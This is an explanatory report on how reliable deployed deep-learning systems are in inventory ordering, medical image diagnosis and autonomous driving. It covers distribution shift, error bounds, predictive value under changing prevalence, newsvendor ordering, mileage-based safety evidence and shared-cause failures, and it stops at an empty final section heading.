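# Reliability of Deployed Deep Learning in Supply Chains, Medical Diagnosis and Autonomous Driving

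## What reliability means in supply chains, diagnosis and driving

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples, with few rules written by a programmer. Retailers use these networks to forecast demand and order stock, hospitals use them to flag findings on medical images, and driverless-car companies use them to interpret sensor data and choose a path. Reliability is how dependably a system does its job within stated limits, under stated conditions and for a stated period. It is hard to establish for neural networks because a network can score well in its developers' tests and then do worse at another hospital, in an unusual month or on a rebuilt road. Often it fails silently, giving wrong output without an error message or warning.

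### How developers build, test and deploy a network

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray or last month's sales of a shampoo. Each layer multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The last one produces the output, which might be a probability of disease, an order quantity or a path for a car. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how the network will respond to an unfamiliar input.

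Training sets the weights. For a diagnostic network, developers collect images that doctors have labelled, compare the network's output with each label, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. When there is no list of right answers, they can use reinforcement learning. The network makes decisions, usually in a simulation, and training makes the decisions that lead to good scores more likely.

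Developers test a model on data they kept out of training. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to order stock for Tmall, a shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on 90-day histories of 50,000 products from July to September 2024, used 5,000 other products from the same months to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 5,000 product histories from February to April 2025. The later data tested whether the network could handle market conditions half a year later, as well as other products. External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period not used to build it.

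After deployment, a network's weights usually stay fixed until someone retrains it, which Alibaba aims to do every month and a half. Conditions change in the meantime. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past use, temperature and humidity, and fail as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy.

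Correct answers also become scarcer once a system is deployed. Every image in a test set has a label, but in a clinic nobody knows the diagnosis yet. Shops have a similar problem during a stockout, because the till doesn't record customers who wanted the item and left without it. Alibaba has to estimate this missing demand from when the item ran out, and then trains the network on those estimates.

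### Three systems, from input to action

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) describes the traditional approach to ordering stock as "predict, then optimize", in which one system forecasts demand and another turns the forecast into an order. Amazon uses deep learning to forecast demand for more than 400 million products a day. Its newer model adds weather and holiday schedules to sales history, and Amazon says it improved regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20%.

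Alibaba's network goes further and sets the order itself. For each product in each warehouse, it receives 190 numbers covering details such as category, supplier, delivery time, coming promotions and season, along with the stock on hand and on its way. It outputs five coefficients, which the software combines with recent sales and demand forecasts to calculate a target stock level. The software then orders any shortfall. Xie and colleagues built in this last step to prevent obvious mistakes, such as a large order for a warehouse that is already full. In their test data, orders typically went out every four or seven days, and the goods arrived five or seven days later.

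To screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, a camera photographs the back of a patient's eye and a network estimates the probability of the disease from the picture. If the probability passes a threshold, the software flags the image and the patient goes to an eye doctor. Networks that read chest X-rays work in much the same way, except that the flag may move the image up a radiologist's reading list.

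Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the test flags, but reduces specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. A doctor looking at a flagged image cares more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease. This value depends on how common the disease is as well as on the network.

**Driving a car.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system's work into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The system used by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, fits these stages fairly well. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) to represent the objects around the car. A slower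 network, trained to relate images to language, handles unusual scenes. It can prompt a detour around a burning vehicle even when the lane beside it is clear. Another component predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

A separate onboard layer then checks that path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this separate check "non-negotiable". Some competitors use a single network to turn sensor data into driving decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that such designs add risk. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but it is an ordinary engineering principle that a second check helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the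 first.

All three systems also need a fallback for when they cannot continue safely. A car can stop, a diagnostic network can pass the scan to a doctor without a verdict, and an ordering system can hand the decision to a human planner.

### Why average accuracy is not reliability

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. Other definitions are similar, but *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) points out that there is disagreement about what counts as performance. Laws, standards and customers determine this for ordinary machinery, while AI developers tend to use a score on a set of test tasks.

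Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They add that the evidence is no longer valid once the model or its surroundings change materially. An average accuracy figure provides little of this information. For example, two networks could each read 90% of scans correctly across ten hospitals, one with about 90% accuracy at every hospital and the other with 95% at nine and 45% at the tenth. The second network would be a poor choice for the tenth hospital despite its average.

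An average also mixes failures that people can plan around with failures that they can't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. If a hospital found that a network did badly on children's scans, it could send those scans to a human reader, but it couldn't do the same for errors scattered at random.

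In practice, networks with the same average score can behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained ten versions of a retinal-image network that differed only in the random starting values for the last phase of training. The ten performed almost equally well on the standard test set, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Chance would not readily explain the increase in variation, although the second set had only 287 images.

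The same experiment also showed a difference in calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. Two of the ten networks had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a buyer comparing them on familiar images would have had no reason to prefer either.

A network's performance can vary as much between patient groups as between cameras. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a network that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Across groups defined by recorded attributes such as race, its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, but its sensitivity ranged from only 0.39 to 0.60, so it missed at least 40% of enlarged hearts in every group. Accuracy was still high because at least half the patients in each group didn't have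 the condition, and the network correctly cleared most of them. When an algorithm chose the groups instead, accuracy ranged more widely, from 0.61 to 0.92. Part of that range probably reflects how common the condition was, since its frequency varied from 8% to 61%.

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored more than 500 image-classifying models on accuracy with familiar data, performance on shifted data, resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs outside the model's domain. The five scores were largely independent. A developer who wants to claim calibration or robustness therefore has to measure it, because accuracy is a poor substitute.

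### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers classify it in several ways and use the names inconsistently, but three kinds cover most cases in these sectors.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images with different contrast and noise, but a tumour should still be labelled a tumour. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), a network's average score over 20 findings was 6% lower on images from one scanner manufacturer than on images from the best-scoring one. The scanner may not be the cause, because mislabelled files may have led the researchers to use poorer images from that manufacturer. Such mix-ups are common when hospitals combine data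 from different machines.

With label shift, how often each outcome occurs changes, but cases of each outcome look the same as before. If a disease becomes rarer, the network still flags the same share of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears the same share of healthy ones (its specificity). But a larger share of its flags are false alarms, so its positive predictive value falls.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. Panic buying is the standard example in supply chains. The season, the price and last month's sales of toilet paper all look ordinary, but demand is several times what it used to be with the same inputs. Days later the inputs change too, because the sales history now includes the surge. A network that treats the surge as a trend may then order far too much just as customers stop buying.

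A real event can have features of both covariate shift and concept drift. For example, a driverless car may plan to leave the freeway by a ramp that its map shows as open but that is closed for roadworks. The cones and barriers are unusual inputs, which makes this partly covariate shift. The mapped ramp also no longer means "drive here", which is closer to concept drift. Hodge and colleagues use a similar example, a car sent through a tunnel because the bridge on its planned route is closed, and conclude that either kind of shift or both could result.

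They ask developers to include such events in the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The safety case applies only within this domain. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A network can also fail on inputs inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, while rare European signs are inside it but may have too few training images. The detector may also misread signs that have plenty of training images, because the training settings that gave the best overall score happened to work poorly for those signs.

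### What an error costs in each sector

The same statistical problem has very different consequences depending on what the network controls.

| | Supply chains | Medical diagnosis | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What an error costs, and whom it hurts** | Lost sales, or idle and spoiled stock; mostly the retailer and its suppliers. Patients or households where medicine, blood or food runs short | A missed disease, or needless tests and worry; the patient | Damage, injury or death; passengers and other road users |
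| **How fast the harm follows** | Days to weeks | Hours for a stroke, years for a slow cancer | Seconds |
| **Whether anyone can undo it** | Usually, with the next order or a price cut | Sometimes, if a second reading comes early enough | A wrong turn, yes; a serious collision, no |
| **Who can step in** | A planner, before the supplier ships | The doctor who reads the scan, where there is one | Onboard checks; in a driverless car, nobody at the wheel |
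| **How soon the error becomes known** | An empty shelf within days; the size of the lost demand perhaps never | False alarms after follow-up tests; missed disease after months, or never | A collision at once; a near miss only if someone reviews the recording |

The row on who can step in makes human oversight of supply chains look somewhat stronger than it is. Alibaba's network covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. If each comes up for review once a week, that makes over 140,000 decisions a day, and no team of planners can check more than a small fraction of them. In practice, people step in when a total looks strange or a customer complains.

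Errors surface later in diagnosis than in driving or supply chains. A car that brakes too late leaves evidence at the scene, but a patient whose small tumour is overlooked by a network goes home reassured. If the cancer appears two years later, someone has to go back to the old image to find out that the network missed it.

The three sectors also could not adopt a single failure rate. Corso and colleagues note that aviation rules can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while medicine sometimes accepts far higher ones because the alternative is risky too. A mediocre retinal network may be worth having in a district with no eye doctor, but there is no comparable justification for a car that drives about as badly as a drunk person.

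### When a supply-chain model is safety-relevant

Formal definitions of safety do not help much here. The definition NIST adopts counts a system as unsafe if it endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Hodge and colleagues include substantial economic loss among the harms that make a domain safety-critical. Read literally, these definitions could cover a warehouse full of unsold stock, and "safety-critical" would no longer distinguish one domain from another.

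A supply-chain model is best called safety-relevant only when its error could leave someone without something their health depends on and no substitute could reach them in time. A model that orders platelets for a hospital meets this test, because donated platelets keep for only about a week and a bleeding patient cannot wait for the next delivery. Models that order insulin, or staple food for an area with a single supplier, also meet it. A model that orders phone cases does not, however much money its errors lose. Overstocking nearly always wastes only money, but overstocking scarce medicines or blood can let units expire that another hospital could have used.

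By this test, the best-known deployments are mostly about money. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* lists JD.com, Alibaba and Amazon, all general retailers, as companies that have used or tried networks that make ordering decisions directly. But the test applies to each item, and a single network can order items that fall on either side of it. In the tests that Xie and colleagues report, the training objective treated a 1% cut in the stockout rate as worth roughly a two-day cut in the time goods sit in the warehouse. That is reasonable for shampoo, but it gives far too little weight to stockouts of insulin, and a network trained this way would run out of insulin too often even if it met its objective.

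Safety-relevant items may also be harder to learn from. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) notes that for many products a year of operations yields only a few hundred observations per item, and a rarely used antidote would yield fewer. The two best-performing policies in that work had established inventory theory built into them, which suggests that developers should not rely on the network alone when data are scarce.

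### What kinds of evidence there are

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a deployed network is reliable, and they answer different questions.

Theory addresses which conditions must stay the same for a test score to carry over into use, and how far performance could fall if they change. In controlled tests, investigators change a particular condition and observe the effect, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the unfamiliar camera. These tests can isolate a weakness, but they don't show how often the condition occurs in real work. Randomised trials and field experiments measure whether people or businesses are better off with the system than without it, at the sites and in the months of the trial.

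Long-term observation measures how often a system fails in ordinary use and whether that rate is changing. It requires a record of the amount of use as well as the failures. When Pan and colleagues examined reports of driverless test cars dropping out of autonomous mode in California, they found that manufacturers would rank differently by raw counts than by counts adjusted for miles driven. Case reports describe how a failure came about and sometimes reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test for. They cannot show how common that cause is, so Pan and colleagues use incident accounts to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

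## Theory: why a good test score does not guarantee good performance in use

Suppose a network classifies 90% of 1,000 test scans correctly. If those scans are a random sample of the scans it will process in use, its accuracy in use is, with 95% confidence, within about two percentage points of 90%. Testing four times as many scans would halve that margin. But the calculation applies only to the pool of cases the test scans came from, and a clinic in another country, or the same clinic two years later, has a different pool.

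Tamang and colleagues distinguish a model's true risk, its average error over all the cases it could be given, from its empirical risk, its average error on a sample. Empirical risk approaches true risk as the sample grows, provided the sample follows the same distribution as the cases in use. Otherwise, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the test distribution, which can differ from the error in use.

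Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that held-out test data are nearly always a random part of the same collection as the training data. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but they may not resemble the data a system receives in a clinic. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat the training set as part of the definition of a system's intended environment. By this definition, an object missing from the training set is outside that environment, even if it is common on the road.

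### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a retinal network reads 95% of images from camera A correctly and 70% of images from camera B. On a test set with nine A images for every B image, it scores 92.5%. In a clinic with the opposite mix, the same network would score 72.5%.

A clinic that knows its own mix can work out the second figure without labelling any new images. It uses importance weighting, which counts each test result more or less heavily depending on how common that kind of image is locally. The method works only under covariate shift and also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of image in the clinic appears in the test set. If the clinic has bought camera C, there are no test results from that camera to reweight. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) call these strong assumptions in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*,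 and add that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically. The clinic can use unlabelled images to see how the inputs have changed, but not whether the right answers have changed with them.

The two-point margin also depends on errors being independent from scan to scan. Scans from one hospital share a scanner, technicians and a patient population, so errors on them tend to occur together. Suppose the 1,000 test scans come from ten hospitals, 100 from each, and errors within a hospital have a correlation of only 0.05. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the estimate is then only as precise as one from about 168 independent scans. The margin grows to about 4.5 points, even for new hospitals of exactly the same kind as those tested.

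### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how large a model's error can be in a new setting, given its error in the old one. Their theorem covers models that give yes-or-no answers. The "source" is the setting where developers trained and tested the model, and the "target" is the setting where it will work. Apart from a term for limited samples, the bound is:

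target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the only one of the three terms that an ordinary test score estimates.

The letter d stands for a divergence, which measures how different the inputs are in the two settings. It depends on the whole family of models that the developers could have produced, such as every possible setting of one network's weights. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all possible pairs, is ½d. If every pair disagrees equally often on the old and new scanners' images, ½d is zero, and it can be as high as 100%.

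The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint model, the model in the family for which that sum is lowest. A small λ means a single model could do well in both settings.

The proof starts with the target cases that the deployed model gets wrong. In each case, either the best joint model is also wrong or the two models disagree. The deployed model's target error is therefore at most the joint model's target error plus the two models' disagreement rate on target cases. By the definition of d, this disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the one on source cases. The models can disagree on a source case only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

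With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%. The bound only sets a maximum, so the actual error could also be 3%.

λ matters even if the inputs don't change at all, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that a divergence of zero may still not be enough. Imagine that a health service widens its definition of the eye disease that needs a referral, so that the right answer changes for 10% of photographs. The photographs are the same as before, so d is zero. But any model must be wrong about those photographs under either the old rule or the new one, which makes λ at least 10%. A network that was perfect under the old rule now has an error of exactly 10%, just as the bound allows. This is concept drift, and no amount of checking the images would reveal it.

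### Why the bound rarely certifies a deployment

The main obstacle is that measuring λ requires labelled cases from the target, and anyone with enough of them to estimate λ could test the network on them instead. Developers without those labels can assume that λ is small, which is often reasonable for a new scanner but often unreasonable for a market in a panic.

The divergence can be estimated without labels, but it is hard to compute exactly. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimate. Finding the best possible classifier is computationally intractable for most families of models, and a worse one underestimates the divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that such approximations are lower bounds, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound.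 The true divergence may also be too large for the guarantee to be useful. A flexible network can tell images from two scanners apart by background noise unrelated to disease, and that alone can push ½d towards 100%.

The term for limited samples grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers a family of models can produce. In large networks, the VC dimension typically exceeds the number of weights. With a VC dimension of one million and 100,000 unlabelled images from each setting, this term adds more than 6,000 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. Researchers call a bound of 100% or more "vacuous" because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the term to ten percentage points would take over 80 billion images from each setting.

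Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this type and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. Twenty-two of the bounds contained a term that nobody could estimate without target labels or an extra assumption. They then evaluated four bounds on handwritten digits and X-rays, in experiments designed so that covariate shift and overlap both held. All four were vacuous at first. These bounds get looser the further training moves a network's weights from a starting guess, and random starting weights are a very poor guess. Some of the bounds became tight when the researchers trained briefly on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the guess, and computed the bound on the rest. The tightest bound without unmeasurable terms used importance weighting, so it relied on the same two assumptions as the camera example.

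Bounds have become tighter since then. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) certifies classifiers that label an image by finding the most similar labelled images, using features from large pretrained networks. The best certificate on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, guarantees an error of at most 23.1%. All eight pretrained networks tested also received non-vacuous certificates on ImageNet-V2, a second collection of images with a shifted distribution. But the method computes each certificate from labelled examples of the target data, so it doesn't help a hospital that has not yet labelled any of its own images.

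Another approach is to make stronger assumptions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) limits how far the inputs may move and how sharply a network's output can change in response, and derives an upper bound on the error from these limits. It also assumes covariate shift, because without some assumption about how answers depend on inputs, the bound would include a term that unlabelled target data cannot determine.

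A hospital is usually better off labelling some of its own scans than computing any of these bounds. If a model is 90% accurate on 400 randomly chosen local scans, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and the hospital does not need to estimate a divergence or λ. The result holds as long as the hospital's scans and patients stay the same.

### Diagnosis: the same test in a healthier population

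Label shift can sharply lower the positive predictive value. For example, if a network with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 10% have the disease, it flags 900 of the 1,000 sick patients and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones. The positive predictive value is 900 out of 1,800, or 50%.

Now a health service uses the same network to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, about 8%, are right.

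| Per 10,000 people | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy but flagged | 900 | 990 |
| Sick but cleared | 100 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are the same in both columns, so a developer who monitored only those three would see no change. But the doctors who follow up the flags would find eleven false alarms for every real case instead of one. Calibration also worsens, because a network that learned at the clinic to give a flagged patient a 50% probability of disease should now give 8%. A negative result becomes more reassuring, since about one in 900 people who test negative has the disease, compared with one in 82 at the clinic.

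This calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Positive predictive value equals sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). To return to a positive predictive value of 50% at 1% prevalence, the network would need a specificity of about 99.1%. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but it would lower sensitivity.

The example assumes pure label shift, in which sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new population, but the theorem cannot establish that they do. People who come for screening often have earlier and fainter disease than people a doctor has already referred. Sensitivity would then fall as well, and 8% would be too optimistic.

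### Stock: the right order for the wrong month

The newsvendor rule is the basic result on how much to order when demand is uncertain. Its name comes from a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning. Let b be the cost of each unit short and h the cost of each unit left over. Suppose the seller has decided on Q papers and is considering one more. It will sell if demand exceeds Q, which saves b. If demand doesn't exceed Q, it will be left over and cost h. The extra paper is worth buying as long as

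b × (chance that demand exceeds Q) > h × (chance that it does not).

The two sides balance when the probability that demand is at most Q equals b/(b+h), so the seller should order up to that quantile of demand.

With b = 9 and h = 1, the quantile is 90%. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the order is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 papers. The seller will run out one day in ten, which is acceptable because buying more papers to prevent it would cost more than it saved.

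If mean demand rises to 150 and the order stays at 126, the chance of a stockout rises from 10% to about 89%. The average shortage rises from about one unit a day to about 25, and the expected daily cost from 35 to 230. The extra cost comes from applying the ordering rule to the old demand distribution. A seller who knew about the change would apply the same rule to the new distribution, order 176, and bring the expected daily cost back to 35.

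Overestimating demand costs less here than underestimating it. If mean demand fell to 50, about 76 units would be left over each day, at a cost of about 76. A shop that suspects conditions have changed but doesn't know how can therefore reasonably lean towards overstocking.

Sales records partly hide the problem because they omit unmet demand during stockouts. If true mean demand is 150 units a day, a shop that stocks 126 sells about 125 a day on average. A network retrained on those sales would estimate that demand has risen by a quarter when it has risen by half. The number of stockouts is a better warning. If the forecasts are right and days are independent, the chance of a stockout on every day of a given three-day period is only 1 in 1,000.

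For a medicine, b is far larger. With b = 999 and h = 1, the rule gives an order of about 162 and a stockout on one day in 1,000. If mean demand rises to 150, stockouts occur on about 28% of days. The extra stock helps, but it is based on the variation in the old data, and a jump in the mean can exceed anything in those data.

### Driving: what miles without a death can show

A record with no failures does not rule out all risk. Suppose a fleet has a fixed chance r of a death in each mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance is 5% when rn is about 3 and lower for any larger r, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on r after n miles without a death.

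This is the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

The best-known application to driverless cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) observed in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 could do it in about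 six weeks. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so the distance is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016.

But 275 million miles is the minimum. A single death raises it to about 435 million by the same arithmetic. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a fleet needs to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

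The rule of three also shows how little an image test can prove about safety. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet the least demanding failure rate in aviation software, one per 1,000 hours. Demonstrating that accuracy would take about 108 million test images without an error. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because one misread image rarely causes a crash when the next arrives a tenth of a second later.

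**Why an update or a new city weakens the inference.** The derivation assumes that r is constant, but r can change when an update alters the network or when a new city brings a different mix of roads, weather and other drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires some road testing for each software version. Developers update their software often, so a fleet may never drive 275 million miles on a single version.

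A long record can also include very little driving in the conditions that matter. Suppose 0.1% of the 275 million miles were on snow. The upper limit for snow alone is then 3 deaths per 275,000 miles, which is 1,000 times the average human rate. The cars may be safe on snow, but the record provides almost no evidence of it. If a tenth of the miles driven in a city were on snow, the record would be compatible with an overall death rate there of about 100 times the human average.

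The old miles still provide some evidence, and statisticians have worked out how much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a few beliefs about the car before the road test, and the method uses the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits them. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

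In the next case, the car moves to a second city after 69 million miles in the first. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than double the 69 million miles needed for the first city. For the first city, the assessor had strong confidence in the car's design, but for the second, the assessor is only 80% confident that the car will do no worse. Driving in the first city cannot resolve the remaining doubt, which is about a difference between the cities. Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city even increase the number required in the second, because the pessimistic explanation becomes that the first city is exceptionally easy.

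*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this approach to a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, hazardous situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter situations without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. Summer driving would not reduce the evidence needed for winter in the same way, because there would be little reason to believe that winter is at least as safe.

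These results are theorems, but they rely on the assessor's beliefs, which are judgements. In the examples, different beliefs change the required distance by a factor of seven or more. The assessment also depends on the quality of the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can overrule a car's planned path. It finds that a log which records failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. It also notes that successive decisions by such a monitor affect each other, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

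### Shared causes: when copies fail together

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second channel, such as a separate check on a car's path. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as glare that blinds both cameras. Shared causes then disable both channels at a rate of 5% × 1/1,000, or 50 in a million. Separate failures that happen to coincide add about one in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the rate for independent channels.

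Making each channel more reliable doesn't close this gap. If each fails only once in 10,000 uses and 5% of those failures are still shared, joint failures are about 500 times as frequent as independence would imply. Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps either. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% reduces joint failures almost fivefold, so designers should usually work on making the channels different, for example by using radar alongside cameras. Under the safety standard for road vehicles, developers can meet the most demanding level with two components built to a lower level, but, as Lohn notes, only if they are properly independent.

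If a hospital sends a scan to another hospital for a second opinion and both use the same network, the second reading will normally repeat the first, including any mistakes. A doctor is a better second reader, though not a fully independent one. If the network and the doctor each miss 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, 1% of cancers get past both, but that share rises to 5% if half of the cancers the network misses are so faint that the doctor misses them too.

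Copying also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If the causes are independent, about one car gets stuck each day, and ten or more get stuck on the same day about once in nine million days. If every failure has a cause common to the whole fleet, such as a faulty map update, all 1,000 cars get stuck together once in 1,000 days on average, and none get stuck on the other days. The average number of stuck cars per day is the same in both cases, but a support team that can easily rescue one car a day could not rescue 1,000.

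Shared forecast errors also affect stock. Suppose 100 shops each have a mean demand of 100 units and a forecast error with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the error in the total is about 2%. If all the shops use one network that misjudges holiday demand in the same way for each of them, the error in the total is 20%, and the supplier has no surplus in one town to send to another.

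Human drivers and doctors make many mistakes, but they make different ones. Lohn argues that this diversity gives some protection against a failure of the whole fleet, but makes it impractical to test every operator in depth. Developers can test one copy of a network thoroughly and repair all the copies with one update. Whether the benefits of copying outweigh the risks depends on how much of the risk is shared, which cannot be determined from a single copy's test score or from any theorem.

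### What is proved and what is assumed

The theorems hold for any network in any sector. Whether their conclusions apply to a particular hospital, warehouse or city depends on assumptions that someone has to check there, mostly with local data.

| Result | What the mathematics proves | What it assumes about the world | How to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Error on similar cases, within a margin | Cases in use come from the same pool, and errors are independent | Label a random sample of local cases |
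| Ben-David bound | A ceiling on error in the new setting | Nothing further, but the ceiling is useful only if d and λ are small | Measure d from unlabelled inputs, where possible; λ needs local labels |
| Positive predictive value | Its value for a given prevalence, sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new population | Follow up flagged patients and a sample of cleared ones |
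| Newsvendor rule | The cheapest order for a given distribution of demand | Next month's demand follows that distribution | Compare actual stockouts with the planned rate |
| Rule of three | An upper limit on a constant failure rate | Miles are independent, with the same software and conditions | Compare failure rates, including minor crashes, across versions, cities and seasons |
| Joint failure of two channels | The joint rate for a given shared portion | The size of the shared portion | Run both channels on the same difficult cases and count joint failures |

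## Controlled tests under changed conditions

Theoretical limits on how far a network's performance can fall when conditions change are often too loose to be useful. Controlled tests measure the fall directly for a particular network and change.

An ordinary held-out test draws its cases from the same collection as the training cases, so it doesn't test a model under changed conditions. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* that accuracy figures from such tests often greatly overstate performance in use.

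### How investigators change the conditions

To validate a model externally, investigators can split the data by site or date instead of at random. For example, in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) developed a network on X-rays from 9,860 patients and then tested it on X-rays from 5,893 more recent patients. These tests capture real changes, but many things change at once, so if the score drops at a new hospital, the cause could be the scanner, the patients or the way local doctors label images.

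Investigators can isolate the effect of image degradation by adding blur, noise or simulated snow to labeled test images and running the network again. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the degradation must explain any drop in accuracy. The method also requires no new labels. However, snow that software adds to a photograph may affect a network differently from real snow.

Forecasters use backtests, in which they train a model on data up to some date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. If the date falls just before a disruption, the backtest shows how well the model would have performed during it. The equivalent for driving is closed-loop simulation, in which the network steers a virtual car and each decision changes the images it receives next.

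### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

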